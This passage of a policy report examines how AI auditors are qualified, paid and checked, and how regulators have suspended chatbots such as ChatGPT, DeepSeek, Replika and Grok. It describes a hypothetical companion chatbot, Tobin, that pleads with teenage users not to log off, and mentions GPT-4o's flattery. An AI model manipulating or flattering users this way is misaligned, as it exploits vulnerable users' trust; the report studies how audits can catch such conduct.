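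California's two laws create a compulsory list of auditors, with no test of skill, and a voluntary designation, whose test the agency has yet to write. Even a supporter, the Transparency Coalition, blurs the difference in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which describes the laws as establishing "a state licensing process for IVOs".

### Should standards come first?

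The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405 because, they said, the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They argued that the field lacked comprehensive standards for audit procedures and robust rules for auditors' professional conduct, and had too few resources for such complex work. They wanted auditors with recognised credentials who would face legal consequences for negligence. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes their letter.

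An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards, with a minimum level for compliance with state law and a higher tier for systems that went well beyond it. The Chamber also objected to this, arguing that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

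The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, replied that the lack of standards was the reason to act. It argued that the lack of reliable rules on who may test AI systems, and how, becomes harder to defend as the systems grow more capable. It wanted a standing body to keep technical requirements up to date, because requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

The legislature then dropped the commission and both tiers. Under the final law, the agency identifies existing standards and consults working groups, but it does not have to write a standard for testing chatbots. The Chamber's complaint about missing standards therefore applies more strongly to the laws California passed than to the draft.

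The EU waited for its standards organisations, which missed two deadlines, and then postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The first audits under Adam's Law are due by January 2029, whether or not good standards exist by then. Instead of waiting for standards, it would be more practical to publish provisional test methods for a few well-defined faults, such as a chatbot pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, and to revise the methods every year.

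### Virginia, New York and Britain

As introduced, Virginia's HB797 would have had the state's information technology agency license independent verification organizations, or IVOs (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). The version that passed only orders a study of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). If the study recommends a framework, it must also consider licensing. The report was due by November 1, 2026.

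The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, is stricter than either Californian law. It would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year and, from January 1, 2029, to choose a state-accredited one. Verifiers would need expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. The state would also set the minimum access that developers must give them, and would review its rules each year as the market and the science changed. But these verifiers would check developers' plans for catastrophic risk, so the bill would not help find auditors for a companion app.

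Britain is starting by qualifying individual auditors rather than firms. According to Brown, the government committed £11 million to an innovation fund in its 2025 roadmap and set up a group to lay the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. This is slower than opening a registry, but customers would learn much more from an assessment of individuals against a skills framework.

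| Scheme | Who judges the auditor's skill | Must companies use it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation body | No | Published in 2025 |
| EU notified bodies | National authority, often relying on accreditation | For some high-risk systems | Designation open, main duties from December 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody before the audit | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | Enacted |
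| California SB 813 | State agency | No | Enacted, criteria due by January 2028 |
| New York S 10373 | State office | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2029 | Bill |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Study ordered |
| UK roadmap | Undecided, probably a professional body | No | In development |

### A team for Tobin

An audit of manipulation, bias, privacy and copyright needs people who rarely work together. Manipulation testing requires people who can write believable teenage characters, design a randomised trial, and recognise a harmless-sounding phrase such as "one more thing" as a tactic. Bias testing needs a statistician who knows how many conversations the test needs, and someone who understands dialects and discrimination law. Privacy testing needs an engineer who can trace a deleted chat through backups and suppliers' records. Copyright testing requires skill in extracting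 memorised text and enough legal knowledge to read a licence.

The audit also needs an experienced lead who can interview staff, recognise when a document doesn't answer the question, and refuse to sign. The table shows a plausible team for one full audit of Tobin, with rough time estimates.

| Role | Main work | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Sets the scope and criteria, interviews staff, signs the report | 10 |
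| Machine-learning engineer | Checks the version, runs simulated users, tests for memorised text | 14 |
| Statistician | Sets sample sizes, measures grading errors, compares groups | 6 |
| Psychologist who works with adolescents | Designs the teenage characters, judges tactics and likely harm | 8 |
| Privacy engineer | Traces deletions, tests for leaks between accounts | 6 |
| Lawyers | Interpret child-safety, discrimination, privacy and copyright law | 4 |
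| Two transcript readers | Check the conversations the software flagged, and a sample of the rest | 12 |
| Total | | 60 |

For comparison, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and dealt mainly with one question.

Several organisations already certify individuals. Brown lists qualifications from BABL AI, ISACA (an association for information-systems auditors) and the IAPP (an association for privacy professionals). These qualifications are useful evidence of study, but a holder may know the principles of AI governance very well and still fail to notice that Tobin pleads only when its memory is on.

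### One accreditation or four?

A single accreditation for "AI auditing" would be too broad. A firm that has calculated hundreds of impact ratios for hiring tools may not know how to measure emotional dependence. Accreditation bodies already approve laboratories for specific tests, so a laboratory approved to measure lead in paint can't claim approval for blood tests. AI auditors could be accredited the same way, with a common core covering independence, sampling, records and reporting, and separate approvals for manipulation, bias, privacy and copyright.

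The drawback is that some faults belong to more than one subject. Suppose a girl tells Tobin that her dog has died, and three weeks later Tobin mentions the dog to stop her from logging off. The privacy specialist may see only that the operator stored the memory with permission, and the manipulation specialist may not ask how Tobin came to have it. The lead auditor should therefore be responsible for looking across subjects. Small firms should also be able to form joint teams, because few could afford all four approvals.

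### Testing auditors with planted faults

The most direct way to test auditors is to give them systems with known faults. Examiners test laboratories in a similar way, using samples whose contents they already know. An accreditation body could build 40 versions of a companion chatbot, plant one fault in each of 20 and leave the other 20 clean. Without the clean versions, an auditor could find every fault simply by failing every system. One faulty version might plead with the user, but only after thirty conversations. Others might offer a crisis line less often to users who write in a particular dialect, repeat one user's secrets to another, or recite pages from a novel that the examiners wrote for the test.

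The examiners would need many faults to show that an auditor's detection rate is high. If an auditor finds all of *n* independent faults, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*) on the auditor's detection rate. Finding all 20 therefore shows a rate of at least 86% for faults of that kind. But if only five of the 20 concerned privacy, the bound for privacy is just 55%. To show a rate of at least 90% in each of the four subjects, an auditor would have to find 29 faults per subject without a miss, or 116 in total.

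Candidates' scores would also depend on how much access they had, as teams' results did when they looked for a model's hidden objective. All candidates should therefore get the access that a real audit would give them. Otherwise, the test will partly measure how much access they managed to negotiate.

Auditors could also learn to pass the test by working out which faults the examiners tend to plant and by trying harder when they know they are being tested. The accreditation body would have to replace the faults regularly and sometimes have an ordinary client submit a system with planted faults, without telling the auditor. Even then, the score would cover only faults that somebody had thought of, so it would be a poor measure of an auditor's chance of noticing an unforeseen problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

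Such exams would be expensive, but the examiners could reuse much of the software and charge candidates a fee. California's agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs, and a planted-fault exam would be the best requirement it could include.

### Are there enough auditors?

Bramwell (2026) argues in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois act relies on a profession that does not exist. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but few standards or practices for testing frontier models are generally accepted.

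Finding enough people is probably the smaller problem. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance products or services, 84 of them specialists. Suppose 50 operators in California need a first audit under Adam's Law, probably an overestimate given the revenue exemption. At 60 person-weeks each, the audits would take 3,000 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 67 people. If every operator waited until the last twelve weeks of 2028, the audits would need 250 people at once, including 33 psychologists who understood both teenagers and chatbots.

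The right combination of skills is scarce. Brown observes that the firms best placed to test AI systems often lack training in assurance, and firms with that training often lack the technical skill. AI companies compete for the same engineers and can usually pay more. An engineer who helped design Tobin's safeguards can't audit them, which further reduces an already small supply.

Self-assessment keeps demand for outside auditors low in Europe, but demand in California could rise sharply in 2032, when small companion apps lose their exemption. A team of the size above would cost a start-up several hundred thousand dollars, so many will look for cheaper auditors. They can't use a registry that doesn't test skill to tell an efficient auditor from a careless one.

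## How auditors are chosen, paid and checked

The usual way of hiring auditors gives even skilled ones a reason to write misleading reports. Suppose Tobin's operator asks three firms to bid for its audit. It picks one, agrees the fee, decides within the law's limits which files and staff the auditor sees, and receives the report. If the report is harsh, the operator can hire a different firm two years later. Auditors know that a reputation for leniency brings in work, so the operator doesn't have to offer a bribe.

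Competition on price makes this worse. An operator that only wants a signed document will take the lowest bid, so a firm that budgets 60 person-weeks for a proper audit will lose to one that budgets 15 because it plans to skip the expensive tests.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence of this conflict from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In their own study, Duflo and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors.

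### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors that filed false reports could lose their certification.

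But the plants hired and paid the auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit, they randomly chose 233 for four changes:

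- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

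The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could check the auditors' figures in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

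Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit.

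The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Auditors reported higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Over time, the people repeating the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

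Gujarat began assigning environmental auditors to plants at random across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. However, Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can still hire auditors to check their own compliance.

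### What carries over to AI

Tobin's operator chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did, so the same temptation exists. The lesson about fees also applies, because an auditor can't do 60 person-weeks of work for the price of 15.

Repeating the measurement is harder. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit, but Tobin may have changed by then, and its replies vary even if it hasn't. The operator would have to keep a frozen copy of the audited version, and the checker would have to compare failure rates. Suppose the auditor reports no pleading in 3,000 conversations, and a checker finds six cases in 300 similar ones. The 95% interval for the checker's rate starts at about 0.7%, and even at that rate the auditor had less than one chance in a billion of seeing no failures. Either the auditor misreported or the two sets of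 conversations were not alike, and the checker should find out which before accusing the auditor.

A larger share of AI audits would also need to be checked. If a checker repeats one audit in five, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 11% chance of escaping every check. AI auditors will do fewer, larger audits, and one who files three false reports has a 51% chance of escaping. To bring that down to 11%, the checker would have to repeat just over half of the audits.

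Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations could examine a leading AI developer, and some of them will have conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For a companion chatbot, two consecutive audits by the same firm would be sensible.

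The most important difference is who reads the audit report. Gujarat's regulator received every report and could close a plant, whereas California's Attorney General will normally receive only a summary written by the operator. Even an honest audit of Tobin may therefore have little effect.

### What TÜV Rheinland had a duty to inspect

An auditor that reports everything it finds can still miss problems if it checks too little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide for almost two decades. It closed in 2010 after investigators discovered that it was passing off cheap industrial silicone as a medical product (Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018)). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system as its notified body, a role for which manufacturers choose and pay the certifier. TÜV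 Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants (DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015)).

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In 2018 France's highest court annulled the appeal court's decision and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

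In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a German patient's case that, under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. In June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim (DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017)).

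French judges found that such evidence had existed. In 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence said TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court, held that when there are signs of non-compliance, a notified body must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced. In another decision that day, the court limited the blame. An appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland's failings responsible for the whole period from April 2001, although it had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the discrepancy should have been noticed at an audit in November 2004.

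A notified body doesn't have to read the purchase records until it has a warning sign, but in PIP's case the warning sign was in those records. An auditor who looks at less will find fewer warning signs and so have fewer duties. Laws on AI audits should therefore require some cross-checks in every audit. Tobin's auditor could compare the number of messages the model's supplier billed for with the number in the operator's logs. If the supplier billed for 90 million and the logs contain 70 million, more than a fifth of the messages are missing from the logs.

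Unannounced checks matter because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can hide evidence. The European Commission has proposed changes to medical device rules that would largely abolish unannounced audits, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The association represents testing companies that sell such audits, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the PIP case supports its argument. An auditor can check a chatbot unannounced simply by opening an ordinary account.

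### Conflict rules in the AI laws

Unlike Gujarat's system, the AI laws in force let a company choose and pay its own auditor. They include conflict-of-interest rules meant to limit the harm this can cause.

| Rule | California, AB 1405 | EU, Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that depends on the result | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Financial interest in the auditee | Banned if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Banned if it creates a conflict of interest |
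| Other work for the auditee | The auditor may not evaluate its own work | No related non-audit services for 12 months before or after the audit |
| Job moves | Limits on individuals before and during the audit | No specific limit |
| Rotation | None | Ten consecutive years at most |

Illinois requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest in the report. That helps readers, but the auditor may not consider a relationship a conflict even if an outsider would question it. China's limit of three consecutive audits by one firm is much stricter than the European limit.

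AB 1405 does not explicitly ban fees that depend on an audit's result. This gap matters more because the version of Adam's Law that had such a ban never took effect. AB 1405 says that "reasonable compensation" for an audit is not in itself a prohibited interest. A fee that doubled if Tobin passed would be hard to call reasonable and would surely impair the auditor's objectivity, but California's agency should still use its power to adopt further standards that say so explicitly.

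The rule on job moves became much narrower as the bill progressed. The earliest text on CalMatters banned auditors from accepting employment with an auditee within 12 months of completing its audit. A later draft also banned them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the enacted law, individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee only "while participating in the audit". The lead auditor could therefore ask the operator for a job immediately after signing Tobin's report. The law also keeps the auditee's former employees off the audit for 12 months only if they had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the work under audit.

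There were good reasons to change the drafts. Their definition of "auditor" included companies, so the ban on auditors the auditee had "employed" in the past year might have stopped a firm from doing two yearly audits in a row. The ban on later employment also needed an exception to California's strong protection of the freedom to change jobs. Narrowing the rule for former employees was reasonable, since having once worked in the operator's payroll office would not compromise someone's independence in an audit of Tobin. Dropping the ban on later employment was a mistake, because an auditor who hopes to work for the auditee has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. A compromise would apply a 12-month ban only to the lead auditor and the people who decide the audit's conclusion.

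The legislature also replaced a flat ban on financial interests with the test of reasonable expectation. The new test covers more kinds of relationship, including business ties, but an auditor who owns a few shares in the operator can now argue that the shares make no difference.

### When the auditor uses AI

An auditor with no financial ties can still depend on the auditee's technology. Auditors use AI models to play users and grade replies, and if Tobin runs on the same model as the grader, both may have the same blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, propose to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

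- **Control.** A company that reviews itself scores 0. An outside firm that the company pays scores 2, and one that a third party appoints and pays scores 3.
- **Shared technology.** An auditing tool from the same model family as the audited system scores 0, and one that shares no trained component with it can score 3. If either side keeps its model secret, the score is at most 1.
- **Evidence.** The system's own account of its behaviour scores 0 and the provider's ordinary logs score 1. Records score 2 if outsiders could detect later changes, and 3 if the provider could not have invented them in the first place.

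The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm that used Tobin's own model to grade Tobin's conversations would get 0, and an auditor that the operator pays could get at most 2. The rules also require a named person, not an AI system, to issue the opinion.

The argument against an AI auditor sharing technology with the system it audits comes from reliability engineering. Suppose the auditor and the system each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1% of faults. If a shared weakness makes both miss the same 4.6% of faults, and their other mistakes are independent, both will miss about 4.9%. Adding more auditors with that weakness cannot reduce the figure below 4.6%.

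Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the 4.6% from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If the correlation between any two judges' mistakes is *ρ*, then *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so nine are equivalent to two when *ρ* is about 0.44. The 4.6% is an upper limit, and those judges were scoring text, not auditing a product. Still, using a grader from a different company may help less than auditors expect.

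The paper calculates that an internal team using an AI tool from the same model family as the system it audits would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This is the paper's most striking figure, but it deserves less weight because it depends on assumed values, including a 60% chance that such a team reports what it finds. Auditors appointed by a regulator do better in the paper's model, but only because the paper assumes that they report every fault they catch, compared with 90% for auditors the company pays. Gujarat provides far better evidence for having a regulator appoint the auditor.

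Genuine records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification tools that recorded 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of each. If Tobin's logs stopped after the first 50 messages of every conversation, they could be authentic and still omit all of its later pleading. The proposal therefore requires auditors to state what each important record covers. They should also publish all three scores, because a 2 on one scale may not be as good as a 2 on another.

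### Which remedies are worth having

Evidence best supports assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees, provided somebody checks their work. California could set fees from a published scale, collect them from operators, and draw each auditor at random from the qualified firms without conflicts of interest. If 50 operators each needed an audit of 60 person-weeks, the audits would take 3,000 person-weeks. Repeating a fifth of the work in half of the audits to check it would add 300 person-weeks, or 10%. Operators would still control access to their files and staff, so auditors would also need an official to call when an operator refused a request.

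Paying auditors in advance is easier to introduce. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's Attorney General got credit rating agencies to require advance payment. An operator that has already paid can't withhold the fee after a bad report, although it can still choose a different auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder to shop for an auditor willing to accept weak terms.

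Rotation is a weak remedy on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. A new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning and, if chosen by the operator, has the same reason to be lenient. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory rotation for companies' financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

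Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it works slowly. In February 2023, almost 13 years after PIP closed, a French court awarded 13 of its victims an average of 16,555 euros each from TÜV Rheinland (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). A small AI auditor might go out of business before it could pay such claims. AB 1405 neither requires auditors to carry insurance nor gives injured families a specific right to sue them. California should require insurance and specify the minimum checks, so that a careful auditor knows when it has done enough.

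A body that inspects auditors could find problems before anyone reports them. The US model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects the largest every year, and can fine them or bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. AB 1405 already makes auditors keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, which an inspector would need. But it provides for investigations only after someone reports a violation, so random inspections would be a small and valuable addition.

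Public-interest researchers can provide another check, because the company neither chooses nor pays them. The academics who measured how companion apps reply to goodbyes did not need the apps' makers to hire them. But a company's terms of service may forbid such tests, and a researcher who breaks those terms risks a closed account or a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith research that follows established good practice. Outsiders' work can't replace an audit, because they can't see Tobin's logs or interview its engineers. But they can test Tobin at any time and publish what they find, which makes it riskier for an auditor to sign a report that leaves out the pleading.

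## Who can order a system suspended today, and what happened when they did

An auditor or researcher can't switch Tobin off, even after proving that it pleads with children. Regulators, courts and some government departments can issue a suspension order, which requires the provider to stop offering a system or one of its functions. They have stopped several generative AI systems since 2023. If a provider ignores a suspension order, the authorities may need a blocking order, which requires internet providers or app stores to cut off access.

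The authorities that issued the orders below acted mostly on press reports and their own inquiries, and in one case on a report from researchers at one of the developer's business partners. Nothing on the public record suggests that an independent audit led to any of the orders.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR allows a data protection authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The authority can do this without going to court, though the company can challenge the decision in court afterwards. The authority needs grounds for finding a breach of data protection law, but doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm. The measure must be proportionate. The article doesn't mention chatbots, but a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so a ban on processing Italian users' data in practice requires the company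 to stop serving Italy.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used this power against ChatGPT in 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the inquiry to press reports of a bug that exposed conversation titles on March 20. On March 30 the authority's president issued the order alone under an urgency rule, and the full board ratified it on April 8, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain what it had done to comply (European Audiovisual Observatory). OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate.

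On April 11 the Garante set its conditions for ChatGPT's return, which Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists. By April 30 OpenAI had to:

- publish a clear notice about how it used personal data, and show it to Italian users before they signed up
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead
- give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to correct false statements about them, or to have the data erased if correction was technically impossible
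- let people object to the use of their data for training
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by May 15 and introduce a proper age-verification system by September 30.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after it went offline there. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given Europeans a new form to opt out of training. These were real improvements, but an inspector could have checked most of them from a new account in an afternoon. The Garante did not set a limit on how often ChatGPT could invent facts about real people or ask for an independent test before the service resumed.

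### The fine that did not survive

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, and had not carried out the earlier campaign.

The court in Rome annulled that decision on March 18, 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company answers to the data protection authority of the EU country where it has its main or only establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected the argument and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the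 Garante had not yet made a final decision when the subsidiary was recognised.

The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out. The court did not rule on the 2023 order either, because that order was not before it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public. OpenAI changed the product in response to the temporary order, which took ten days. The reasoned decision had almost no effect, after 19 months of work.

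The Garante would find it harder to repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI today. It would normally have to leave the case to Ireland's data protection authority, or use an emergency procedure that limits national measures to three months. If a company has no European establishment, any of the EU's national authorities can act against it without these limits.

Replika, one of the companion apps whose goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues tested, is a closer match for Tobin. The Garante ordered its American maker to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, two months before it acted on ChatGPT. It relied on press reports and tests showing that the app gave children sexually inappropriate replies and did not check their ages. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an order based on a test of the product's behaviour, but a few alarming conversations are an evaluation, not an audit.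 The Garante fined the company €5 million in 2025.

### DeepSeek's partial compliance

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became popular worldwide in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante sent questions to its two parent companies, which replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) describes the order as urgent and immediate. Unlike the order against OpenAI, it was "definitive", though Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) allows for a different decision at the end of the inquiry.

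The Garante relied on the companies' own answers and on what its staff read in DeepSeek's privacy policy. Nobody needed to audit the model, because the complaint concerned where the data went and on what legal basis. *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* (D'Ottavio, 2025) describes a measure against the chatbot service, which is much narrower than a finding about the model behind it.

DeepSeek disappeared from Italian app stores, but Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported at the time that people who had already installed the app could go on using it and that the website still worked. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian market, so it cut off its own users and negotiated. A company that denies the regulator's jurisdiction has less reason to do either, and the regulator then has to find an intermediary that will act. Cross-Border Data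 Forum described the ban as still in place in March 2026 and said it had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. That overstates the ban's effect, at least for the first weeks, because the website still worked.

### Ireland stops one use of data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies, and it has generally sought to stop one use of data rather than a whole service. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical measures such as removing identifying details. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September without a ruling.

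Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered information about other people, and X used it for training. In November 2026 the commission called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO.

X paused the collection in response to a request, not a binding order. A request is quick and there is no order to appeal, but the public learns little about the evidence or when the practice may resume. Pausing collection also leaves any Grok Bot data already in a trained model's weights, and removing it raises the legal questions about models and anonymity that the EDPB addressed in Opinion 28/2024. An independent auditor could check whether X has kept to the pause by tracing a sample of Grok Bot's records to see whether any enter a training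 set after the promised date.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok edit it to show them undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. This estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that extrapolated from a sample of images made over 11 days. The daily rate, about 2,100 images, is useful for comparing how quickly authorities acted.

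Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. In both countries a government body ordered the block without first going to court. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent two notices that month to X and its sister company xAI, and concluded from their replies that they relied too heavily on users to report harmful images. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, after X had added safeguards, and Indonesia lifted its block conditionally on February 1. Neither government waited for an audit, and they hardly needed one to know something was wrong, because the images were public. An audit would have been more useful after the safeguards were added, to check whether they worked.

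They did not fully work. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation the same month, and *Reuters* later found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when the user said the people shown had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom announced further restrictions on Grok and moved on to deciding whether X had broken its duties.

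Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must ask a court to have a service blocked. The court can order payment and advertising companies to withdraw their services or, if that would not prevent significant harm, order internet providers and app stores to cut off access. Normally Ofcom must first find a continuing breach, but for an interim order it's enough that a breach is likely and the risk of harm is too serious to wait. The court's involvement protects lawful services from a hasty regulator, and the interim route means getting an order needn't take nine months.

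The European Commission's investigation, also opened in January, remained unresolved on December 3, when Vergnolle wrote. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Cutting off access is the last resort, and several conditions must hold:

1. The authorities have exhausted their other powers.
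2. The breach continues and causes serious harm.
3. It involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.
4. The national regulator where the company is based, which for X is Ireland's, has demanded an action plan from the company's management and found the response inadequate.
5. That regulator has given interested parties at least two weeks to comment, and a court then agrees.

The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can allow extensions. At the rate of early January, users would have made about 29,000 more images of children during the two-week comment period alone. Tobin's pleading would probably never qualify, because it is hard to describe as a crime that threatens life or safety.

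X had been subject to yearly independent audits under the same act since 2023. But Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although Grok was part of the network. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". An auditor who examines only the risks a company has listed can miss the most important one, even if the audit is careful. Vergnolle, a critic of X who wants tougher enforcement, argues that the Commission should forbid platforms to leave integrated services out of their risk reports, and Grok's omission strongly supports that argument.

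The Garante took a milder approach to deepfakes. After complaints, it formally warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and the undressing app Clothoff, according to Garante Privacy (2026). Through a warning, the regulator tells users they may be breaking the law, but the function stays available.

### What the AI Act adds

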